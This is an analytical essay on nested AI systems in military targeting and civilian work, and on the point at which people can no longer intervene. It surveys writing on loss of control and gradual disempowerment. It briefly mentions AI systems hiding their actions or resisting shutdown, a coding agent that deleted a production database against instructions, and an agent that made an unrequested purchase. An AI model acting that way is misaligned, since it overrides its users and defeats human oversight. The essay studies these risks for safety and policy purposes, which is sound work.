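# Nested AI systems in military and civilian decisions, and the point at which people can no longer intervene

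## What nested AI systems are, and what it takes for a person to intervene

In a nested AI system, one AI system calls, instructs or relies on the output of others, which may do the same in turn. Armed forces, companies and governments increasingly use such systems, so one person's request can set off a long series of machine steps that nobody reviews individually. The usual safeguard is a person who can intervene. The worry is that nesting could take a system past a point of no return, after which people can no longer stop or correct it before it does serious and lasting harm. Nobody has measured that point for a whole army or society. The relevant evidence comes from written argument, simple mathematics, experiments on human supervisors, wargames and the record of systems already in use.

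"Nested AI" is not an established term in this debate. Searches of the web, preprints and the news found no author who uses it as a set phrase, though several describe the same thing under other names. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) refers to delegation chains and delegation networks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "multi-agent systems", and *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses "distributed agency". "Nested" is useful here because it covers both software agents and the simpler classifiers and planning tools that feed them, and a chain that plans air strikes may well contain both.

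### Agents, orchestrators and three ways to nest

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. As Reid and colleagues describe it, a language model produces a plan, and surrounding software, called the harness, turns the next step into an action, such as running code or sending a message. The result goes back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. By their definition, a program without this loop of planning, acting and observing is not an agent, however sophisticated it is. "Planning" here means only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it. Developers can also use the harness to add an approval checkpoint, which pauses the agent until a person approves.

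An orchestrator is the agent at the top of a nested system. It divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives a civilian example from 2025. When a user asks a question, the lead agent writes a strategy and creates subagents, usually three to five at once, which search the web and return condensed findings. The lead agent may then create more subagents. Another agent adds citations, and the user receives a finished report. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. In the 2025 design, the lead agent also could not redirect a subagent after launch and had to wait for the whole batch to finish, so neither it nor the user could intervene mid-run.

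In a pipeline, which has no such commander, one system's output is the next system's input, and the parts need not be agents. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes three tools that can be linked this way, which the US Army tried out at an exercise in 2020. A ground station called TITAN compiles data from many sources, software called Prometheus identifies threats in that data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs the targets with weapons.

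Systems can also become nested without anyone designing the combination, as when a firm's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, describes such interactions with the agents of partners, suppliers and customers. Reid and colleagues warn that they can lead to failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach". They distinguish settings where organisations have agreed on shared rules from open settings with no central authority. Opposing militaries would be an extreme case, since their systems respond to each other but the two sides share neither rules nor an off switch.

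A single owner can halt an orchestrator or a pipeline, at least in principle, but when several owners' systems react to each other, each owner can withdraw only its own. Long chains create another problem, whoever owns them. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management theory the term "zone of indifference", which means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Current models comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety filter, so a slight misreading of the original request can pass down the chain without any agent questioning it.

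### A strike request, from question to draft order

Suppose a commander asks for options against missile launchers that threaten a river crossing, and a chain of AI systems produces them. The chain is hypothetical, but its first three systems resemble the Army's 2020 tools. As for the fourth, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors already advertise language models that write briefings and draft reports.

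One system fuses satellite images, drone video, radar returns and intercepted calls into a single map of moving objects. Another classifies one of those objects as a launcher, with 85 percent confidence. A planning system compares weapons that could be used against it, estimates the civilian harm from each and ranks three options. A language model then writes up the top option as an order, with coordinates, a time and a unit. The commander receives the order minutes after making the request and only has to sign it.

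| Stage | What the commander sees | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing sensor data | One vehicle's track on a map | The software joined a radar contact to a video clip taken an hour later, on the assumption that both show the same vehicle |
| Identifying targets | "Launcher, 85%" | The runner-up label was "fuel tanker" |
| Ranking options | Three strikes, each with a low estimate of civilian harm | The discarded options; the estimate assumes a launcher and leaves out secondary explosions |
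| Drafting the order | Clear prose, ready to sign | All of the doubts above |

The detail about secondary explosions is real and comes from a US military investigation of a 2015 strike in Raqqa, cited in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the invented case, two blind spots combine. If the vehicle is a tanker, the blast will be far larger than estimated, because the software ruled out a tanker when it made the estimate. No component has malfunctioned. The 85 percent applies only to the identification stage, so it is not the chance that the order is sound.

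Holland Michel discusses almost the same chain in the ICRC report, in which one system identifies a threat, another plans a response, and another picks the weapon. An error in any of them can spread to the others, and fewer people are between the stages to catch it. Those who remain would probably be unable to evaluate every part of the linked output, and could decide only whether to trust the system. In a human staff, an imagery analyst who doubted the identification could say so before anyone picked a weapon. Torges (2026) makes the related argument in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that militaries survive single mistakes and illegal commands partly because the officers and soldiers who carry out orders exercise independent judgement in narrow circumstances, and that automation can remove those people.

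Commanders still have decent reasons for wanting the chain. Human staffs make mistakes too, and Holland Michel mentions an experiment in which a planning tool cut a sixteen-hour process to twenty minutes. Even the Red Cross accepts that faster and wider analysis may help commanders spare civilians.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hospital tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans and scores its probability, for a radiologist or emergency doctor to review. If the hospital added software that sorts the waiting list by that score and a language model that drafts the report, the radiologist would be in roughly the same position as the commander. A scan with a bleed the tool had missed would reach the radiologist late, with a reassuring draft report attached.

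### Five steps, and a failure at any one

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and stress that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the power to take it. Intervention has five necessary steps: the person must notice that something may be wrong, understand it well enough to judge, decide to change course, act through a control that works, and have that action take effect before the harm is irreversible. Accidents with older, simpler automation show how people fail at particular steps.

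A problem is hard for the commander to notice because the page looks fine. People who supervise agents also face a stream of permission requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The crew that shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 had noticed the aircraft but misidentified it. Stress and overload probably contributed, according to the ICRC report. Operators of the same system on another ship judged that the plane's behavior was not hostile, and both crews had access to transponder data that identified it as civilian.

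The operators who shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020 likely knew that their air-defence systems received no data from air traffic control. This gave them a reason for doubt, but it did not change their decision to fire.

In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* could tell that something was wrong but failed to correct it in time. DiNapoli describes how steering control shifted by accident from one station on the bridge to another. The crew tried to regain control but were confused about which station had it, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely.

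A stop order can arrive too late even when the person giving it does everything right. Tomašev and colleagues give everyday examples of actions that an agent cannot undo, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider.

All five steps also share the same limited time, so the longer the commander spends trying to understand the label, the less time is left to recall the aircraft. Nesting can leave less time to intervene, because faster machine steps bring the harm sooner and hidden steps make the situation slower to understand.

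### Loops, decision support and meaningful control

Officials usually describe a person's ability to intervene in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input. A 2024 White House framework uses the first term in a rule on nuclear weapons, which forbids US agencies to use AI in a way that removes a human "in the loop" from the critical steps behind a president's decision to use them.

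DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. One objection is that a person's position depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping distance. The gap is wider for the commander, who is in the loop for the order, which needs a signature, but out of it for the fusing and labelling, which finished before the page appeared. DiNapoli's other main objection is that "in the loop" sets no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on counts as in the loop.

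The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons has a similar weakness. A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, in the Pentagon's definition, can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini say the crucial difference is the role each gives people in controlling it. This distinction has large legal consequences. None of the three tools from 2020 is a weapon, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers none of them. Yet if a commander can only trust or distrust the output, the recommendation comes close to being the decision. That doesn't make every military use of AI suspect. Wood and colleagues rightly insist that critics name the system they mean, since an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another.

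Meaningful human control is meant to supply the missing standard, but states have not agreed on a definition. Definitions generally require that a person has enough time, information and power to decide, beyond giving formal approval. DiNapoli compares proposals from four organisations, three of which require an ability to intervene, and considers them too strict because at least thirty countries already use defensive systems with some autonomy. DiNapoli argues that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", and that much of the shaping can happen earlier, in design and testing. This argument is persuasive for a gun that fires only at incoming shells, but much less so for chains of agents, because developers build agents to be flexible and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, cannot list every possible sequence of actions in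 advance.

### Three senses of "impossible"

In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it was probably no longer possible to keep a person in the loop each time a machine decides something (quoted in DiNapoli). This could be impossible in several senses, which call for different remedies.

A person may be too late to intervene. The Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of shells at them. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics consider the human already out of the loop. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing on AI targeting in September 2026 also complained about speed. Slowing the system down, where the threat allows it, would help people intervene in time.

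The matter may also be too complex to judge. Even with a week to study the page, the commander might be unable to tell whether the label is right, because the evidence for it is elsewhere. Showing more of the chain's workings could help, but Holland Michel cautions in the ICRC report that dense displays of uncertainty can overload people and make their decisions worse. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, in its companion report on managing the risks of agents, lists interruptibility and legibility as separate principles. This seems correct, because being able to stop a system is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to stop it.

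The remaining sense is that people depend on a system too much to switch it off, even though the switch works and they understand the fault. One source said the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets, handles data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process". An army that has organised itself around such output cannot quickly go back to manual work. Operators' skills also decay. Mitchell and colleagues revive what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Keeping the system on is still a choice, which people could reverse if they accepted the disruption. This matters because definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be permanent. To limit the disruption, an organisation has to pay trained staff to practise work that the software already does.

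## How analysts have described the point of no return

Writers have described how people could lose the power to intervene since at least 1960, long before AI agents existed, but they disagree about where the point of no return lies. Some say it comes when machines act too fast for people to react, others when switching the machines off would do too much harm. Nearly all of this writing is argument with little data behind it, so it can show that a way of reaching that point is plausible, but not how close anyone is to it.

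### Early warnings about speed and understanding

Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, gave the earliest clear description of the point of no return in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people built it. He granted that humans may be able to understand any machine "sooner or later", but the machine may have finished its task long before then. Checkers programs of the time could already beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

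Wiener also saw that a working off switch is not enough. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand, because no signals report the position of the limbs. Someone supervising a fast machine may likewise be able to stop it but lack the information to know when. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner is ruined because the factory makes bottles faster than the owner learns that they won't sell, even though nothing there happens in milliseconds. Wiener thought the same problem would arise wherever two controllers work on very different time scales.

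The article applies this to nuclear war. A learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points". Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

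Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, emphasised comprehension rather than speed in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that teams write and patch large programs over many years, and members move on, until nobody knows the rules by which the program reaches its results. By then the organisation depends on the program, and people keep adding to it because any substantial change might break it beyond repair. Weizenbaum probably overstated this last step, since organisations do replace old software, at great expense. But a nested AI system can be this hard to understand from the start, rather than after years of changes, because its parts may come from suppliers who never saw each other's work.

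Military writers developed similar ideas about warfare. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Adams (2001) argued that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for humans to direct, in surroundings too complex for them to follow. The number of weapons matters as much as their speed, because ten thousand drones would be hard to supervise even if each one were slow.

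In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reported that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, at which human cognition could no longer keep pace with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat (CNAS, 2017). The army also recognised the importance of people and machines working together, so the singularity was a forecast that some of its thinkers debated rather than an agreed plan to remove commanders.

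Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that analysts had also announced the end of the human fighter in earlier periods, and judged the latest reports exaggerated. This is a fair warning about forecasts in general, but by 2024 the Pentagon's own AI chief doubted that a person could stay in the loop for each machine decision, so Adams seems to have been early rather than wrong.

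### A point that can pass before anything happens

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defined the "point of no return" in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong titled "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over". It is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it by much, and Kokotajlo argues that this is the date that matters. It could come years before an AI takeover. For instance, AI-written persuasion might wreck public debate, or influence might pass to people who do not care about the risk.

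Kokotajlo's definition would put an army's point of no return well before any disastrous strike. It might fall on the day the last staff able to plan without the software retire, or the day a government signs away its right to inspect the code. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what people could still have achieved if they had tried. Nobody can observe that directly, so two well-informed people could disagree for years about whether the point had passed.

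The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control in a way that is easier to apply: one or more general-purpose AI systems escape everyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" (quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, 2025). The report's 2025 edition describes two ways this could happen. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine their supervisors, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results.

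A commander who signs an order drafted by a chain of AI systems is a small example of passive loss of control, in which no component resists human intervention. This makes passive loss harder to recognise than active loss. When a tired officer approves the fortieth plausible-looking order of the day, there is no visible violation like the one an agent leaves when it disables its own monitoring.

### Dependence that nobody decides on

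*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how passive loss could spread through an economy and an army, a process it calls "erosion of control". It starts when managers who refuse to let AI guide decisions lose to rivals who allow it. Once AI-run operations set the pace, firms need still more AI to keep up. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure would risk collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. The paper calls this stage "irreversible entanglement". Governments then find that removing AI from the armed forces would leave them outmatched. In this account, people give up power through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without a machine ever seizing it.

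Hendrycks and his co-authors compare dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which no country can turn off without immense harm. The comparison also weakens their argument, because engineers still run the grid, repair it and shut down parts of it, even though modern societies depend totally on electricity. Since dependence does not by itself remove control, their argument must rest mainly on people losing skill and understanding. Whether that happens depends on training budgets and staffing, so a general argument cannot settle it.

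The advice Hendrycks and colleagues give also fits awkwardly with their diagnosis. They warn that military competition forces governments to rely on automated defences, but elsewhere in the same paper they call AI-enabled weapons, and the careful integration of AI into command, "increasingly essential". They recognise the problem, and list meaningful human control over AI-supported command among the problems that require continual adaptation and have no one-off technical fix. A reader could reasonably take the tension as evidence for their thesis, because even people who warn about this reliance do not think their country can avoid it.

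Besides slow erosion, the paper describes two faster routes: someone could deliberately release a powerful agent, or automated AI research could advance faster than its safeguards. Its example of the second route is ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person. Even if together they sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and people would have only that year to review it.

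Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the slow route to politics in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States have had to pay attention to their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. The economy, culture and the state could each drift away from those interests, and drift in one could reinforce drift in the others. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts gradual disempowerment among the military dangers that arms control should address.

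Torges's worry about the officers and soldiers who carry out orders is the sharpest military version of this argument, because a ruler whose army runs on software needs fewer people's consent to use it. The weakness of the wider argument is its assumption that people would not use their votes, property and laws to protect themselves while these still had force. The argument also requires AI to replace most human labour. If armies and employers still need large numbers of people for some tasks, those people keep some bargaining power.

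### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what the phrase "loss of control" covers and found no agreed meaning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this covers events that have already happened. A coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent told only to find the cheapest option bought it. The safety report's definition excludes both cases because the users could easily regain control. A US Senate bill has an even broader definition, which includes any AI system that deviates from its operators' rules.

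Stix and her co-authors went through 130 works and collected 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They placed those 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which in their image means stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, not standing the fallen ones up again. The graph suggested three degrees:

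- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. The deleted database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. An example is an AI system that escalates a conflict until both sides bomb each other.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

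The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion in damage. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and the researchers adjusted the figure for inflation. They convert dollars to a 100-point scale with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100 and the $1.4 billion line scores 62. On this logarithmic scale each tenfold increase in damage adds just under seven points.

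The team had no separate estimate for persistence, so it used the same dollar figures on both axes, reasoning that harm which lasts longer usually costs more. The graph therefore has only one measured dimension. It cannot show a condition that is permanent but has little financial cost, such as an army's inability to function without its targeting software while that software works well. Stix and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation by listing scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge as a subject for future research and by leaving disempowerment out of scope.

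The threshold also works poorly for military cases. A mistaken strike on a fuel tanker beside a river crossing would probably rank as a deviation, even if it killed dozens of people, because the economic damage would be far below $1.4 billion. That ranking may be right for a national emergency planner, but it is plainly wrong for a commander or the victims' families, since the deaths of bystanders cannot be reversed.

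### A state of vulnerability

The more useful idea in the Apollo report is the "state of vulnerability". Society enters this state when an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The report compares it to sitting on a powder keg. People may create the condition by granting an AI system wide permissions in a sensitive setting because competitors have done so, or the system may exploit weaknesses to gain access nobody intended it to have.

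The trigger can be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction" in a system whose goals are fine. The report gives an example from older language models. When users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the model explained the word "distribute", because the string was so rare in training that the model had never learned to handle it. This mattered little in a chatbot, but an equivalent glitch in a classifier that feeds a strike planner could kill someone, and solving the alignment problem would not remove it.

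Stix and colleagues argue that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because each change to a system or its surroundings creates a new chance of a trigger, and that society should therefore expect a disaster eventually. This conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. If every deployment carried at least a one percent chance of disaster, enough deployments would make disaster almost certain. But if engineers reduced the chance quickly enough with each deployment, the total risk could stay small however long deployments continued. Stix and colleagues defend their conclusion with the precautionary principle, but that is a rule about how to act when the odds are unknown, not evidence of what the odds are.

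The distinction between a condition and its trigger still holds despite this objection. It explains why it is so hard to say when control was lost, something the report calls a "creeping problem". Investigators could time an accident to the second and still disagree about when the last realistic chance to prevent it had passed.

### Control over what?

Chin and colleagues think writers on loss of control should first define control, which hardly any of them do. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, command over a machine is one possible means of achieving people's goals. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so is still hungry.

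On their account, a person or group needs four things to be in control. The person or group must be able to choose and change goals. They need a control loop that senses what is happening, decides and intervenes. The loop must have "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the parts of the system must pursue goals that fit the overall goal and one another.

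In the strike chain, suppose the commander wants to protect the river crossing without killing civilians. The loop has a sensing fault, because the runner-up label "fuel tanker" is left off the page. It also lacks variety, since the commander can sign or refuse but cannot send an analyst to look again. The planning software's goal does not quite match the commander's either, because it minimises civilian harm on the assumption that the target is a launcher. The commander has lost control of the outcome without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that AI can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, and at levels of ability far below superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly everything.

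They also insist that control is relative to a person and a level. An army may keep control of its campaign while one of its commanders loses control of a strike, and the people living near the crossing never had any. This definition is so flexible that it covers too much. A government whose budget fails to end a recession would also count as having lost control, because it set a plausible goal and missed it. They accept that losses of control in their sense "have existed for a long time", but a definition that includes ordinary failures cannot also be used to identify the threshold that worries the other writers. It is more useful as a checklist for finding out what has failed and for whom.

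### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Sudden or gradual? | Can people reverse it? | Must the AI have wrong goals? | Who loses control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Either; news reaches people more slowly than the machine acts | Not after the action is complete | No, though wrong goals make it worse | The operator or owner; in nuclear war, the nation |
| Weizenbaum | Gradual | Only at great risk to the system | No | Organisations that rely on the program |
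| Adams, and the Chinese thinkers in Kania | Gradual, up to a threshold of speed or complexity | Not by the side that must keep pace | No | Commanders |
| Kokotajlo | Either, and possibly unnoticed | No, by definition | No | People working to reduce AI risk, and then everyone |
| *International AI Safety Report*, active | Either | No clear path back | In most scenarios | Everyone |
| *International AI Safety Report*, passive | Usually gradual | No clear path back | No | Those who delegate, and those affected |
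| Hendrycks and colleagues, erosion | Gradual | In theory, at a prohibitive cost | No | Managers, governments and the public |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | Perhaps not | No | Citizens, and eventually humanity |
| Stix and colleagues | Slow build-up, sometimes a sudden trigger | Bounded loss yes, strict loss no | No; a malfunction is enough | From one country to all of humanity |
| Chin and colleagues | Either | Depends on what has failed | No | Any person or group with goals |

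The accounts agree most that people can lose the ability to intervene even when an AI doesn't have the wrong goals. Only the active scenario depends heavily on an AI that works against its supervisors, so research that made every model faithful to its instructions would leave open most of the routes to the point of no return. It would still help, because a chain of systems is easier to stop when they report uncertainty than when they conceal it. But an honest system can still act too fast for people to intervene, and people can still forget how to manage without it.

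Writers disagree less than they seem to about how suddenly people lose the ability to intervene, because they are often timing different things. Dependence builds over years, but an accident may take seconds. An army could spend a decade removing its human analysts and then discover in one night that nobody can check a warning of attack. Someone tracking staffing would have seen the loss coming, though it would seem sudden to anyone watching only for accidents.

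The definitions conflict mainly over what counts as irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues call an entanglement irreversible when undoing it would be ruinously expensive, whereas the extinction of a species cannot be undone at any price. Treating the two alike obscures the fact that governments can still choose to undo an entanglement, since the expense may be worth it and preparation can reduce it. A dependence that people could have reversed within a year may also lead to a strike that they cannot reverse.

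Writers on AI risk tend to say that "humanity" loses control, which fits extinction but few other outcomes. In most military cases, somebody else gains control. A general who can no longer halt a targeting system may have lost that power to a minister, a contractor or the enemy. Any claim that "people can no longer intervene" therefore needs to specify which people and at which level of decision.

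### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and reject the view that it could slip out of human control. In their account, a capability developed in a laboratory affects the world only after organisations build products around it and rearrange their work. Organisations do this most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and customers insist on evidence. The delay leaves people time to notice and correct faults.

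Narayanan and Kapoor also separate control from the problem of giving an AI the right goals. Engineers already use audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and narrow access rights to control machinery far stronger than they are and software they do not fully understand. A supervisor can limit what a system has access to without being smarter than it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become this kind of supervision. They doubt that competition always erodes safety, and point to self-driving cars, where firms with poor safety records fell behind a more careful one.

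This argument is a strong reply to stories in which one clever system escapes and takes over within days, but a much weaker one to stories about dependence. People can become entangled with AI systems as gradually as they did with electricity, and the incomprehensible programs Weizenbaum described were a normal technology. Slow adoption helps only if somebody uses the time to preserve the alternatives.

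Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor openly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap for this question. The constraints on AI that they rely on are real, but most of them are civilian. An army has no customers who can leave after a bad accident, its tests are often secret, and an enemy gives it a reason to hurry. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that the US Defense Department has begun to roll out AI for broad operational use, rather than confining it to narrow experiments.

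### The case that people are the weak part

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, accept that people will lose direct control of fast wars and doubt that keeping them in the loop will fix this. Hill and Gerras (2024) criticize the official hope that humans working with AI will outperform either alone. They illustrate their criticism with an episode of the 1950s comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that speeds up. When they cannot keep up, they hide the chocolates in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

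Their reasoning has three steps. First, sensors, drones and networks create more decisions, which are harder and must be made faster. Then a bottleneck forms wherever a person must approve something, and each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date. Finally, people improvise to clear the backlog, because asking for help is useless when everyone is overloaded and giving up is against military culture. They may bundle many machine recommendations into one approval, or barely check each one, as one Israeli officer admitted doing when he spent about twenty seconds per target. They may also change the settings without permission so that the software handles more cases on its own or displays less detail.

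After any of these improvisations, the records still show a human decision. Hill and Gerras call the result an illusion of control, and the term seems right. Their argument holds even if machines have no better judgement than people, because good judgement helps little when decisions come too fast for people to use it. They add that an AI built to weigh risks to human life might choose more compassionately than an officer with an AI adviser, but their support for this is thin. They cite research in which people thought of job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had picked them, which is suggestive, but hiring is very different from combat.

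The conclusion that lethal AI without human intervention is probably inevitable depends on the pace of decisions being fixed. Defenders against incoming missiles can't slow down, because the enemy sets the deadline. An army listing buildings to bomb next week has no such deadline, and it decides how many to add each day. Where commanders can slow the pace, a bottleneck in human review is a reason to do so.

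Hill and Gerras also borrow Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems are bound to fail occasionally if they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for correction. They use it to argue against human improvisation, which can upset such a system in unforeseen ways. But removing people usually tightens the coupling, so the theory counts at least as much against full automation. Removing people also removes dissent, such as the second ship's correct reading of Iran Air flight 655.

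### Limits set in advance

If a late override is unreliable and full automation is dangerous, people can try to exercise control earlier. Wiener advised this in 1960, and the idea now has a military and a philosophical version.

Santoro gives a military example in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van. They can fail to stop a real attacker or kill innocent people, and any rule that reduces one error increases the other. Santoro argues that balancing the two is a matter of law, doctrine and politics, so leaders should decide how to do it before deployment and build that decision into the system. In Santoro's view, a frightened soldier with seconds to decide is the wrong person to set national policy on acceptable civilian deaths. Santoro answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by saying that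 a situation strange enough to defeat a well-trained system would probably defeat an exhausted operator too.

Under this scheme, operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was drifting or producing odd results and step in then, but they would not second-guess each engagement. Santoro sees no conflict with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify at what stage people must exercise that judgment.

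Santoro is persuasive about who should set the balance, but the claim about overrides applies only to an operator who has no more information than the system has. Operators sometimes do have more, such as a radio call, a view from the window, or knowledge that a wedding is taking place. Errors made at the design stage are also repeated in the field. A badly calibrated model makes the same mistake about ten vans, whereas ten tired soldiers will make different ones. And a nested system may have no single balance to set, because the suppliers of the classifier and the planner each pick their own threshold, and the error rate of the chain depends on how the two interact.

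*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem philosophically, using the example of a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and a monthly review of the overall pattern would come too late to stop a breach of confidentiality. The paper proposes "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, its principal writes a normative agenda of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. Afterwards the principal inspects the logs and revises the agenda for the next round.

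Managers have long delegated in a similar way, by setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. But according to Baum and colleagues, an employee also absorbs unwritten expectations through training and conversation, and can answer if asked why something matters. Nobody can count on this with an AI agent, so the principal must write down the broader purposes that a good employee would pick up. Baum and colleagues hold the principal responsible for what the agent does, regardless of fault, because the principal had the earlier chance to take precautions.

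They do not offer this as a replacement for intervention during the run. The conditions for handing a matter back work only if someone is awake, informed and able to act when one is met. Baum and colleagues are more cautious than Santoro, who leaves operators in the field mainly to watch for drift. They consider supervision of overall patterns too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only once they have accumulated. This limitation may be tolerable with emails, but with air strikes several people could die before a pattern emerges.

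Limiting what a system can reach is a blunter form of advance control that requires less of the people involved. Stix and colleagues at Apollo recommend that organisations keep AI out of some settings altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, and elsewhere give a system only the tools and permissions its task requires. For example, an agent without access to the email server cannot send a disastrous email, no matter what it has misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar limits, although they disagree with the Apollo team about nearly everything else. Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last, because each one makes the system less useful and a competitor may do without it.

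Nesting makes it especially hard to rely on rules written in advance. Baum and colleagues write that an agenda can fail in its specification, its translation for the agent, the agent's compliance or the inspection afterwards. In a chain of systems, each hand-over adds another translation. A rule such as "do not strike if civilians may be present" can reach the planning software as a numerical limit on estimated casualties, and the estimate may come from an earlier system that never received the rule. Whoever wrote the rule would need to inspect every hand-over, not just the first instruction and the final order.

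Revising the rules after each round also assumes there will be another round. The research leader can apologise for a bad email and tighten the agenda by the afternoon. An air force can correct a targeting rule after a wrongful strike, but the correction applies only to later strikes. For a system that advises on nuclear retaliation, revision faces the problem Wiener described for learning machines, because the experience that would reveal the flaw in the rules could kill the people who need to revise them.

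## Simple models of when human review fails

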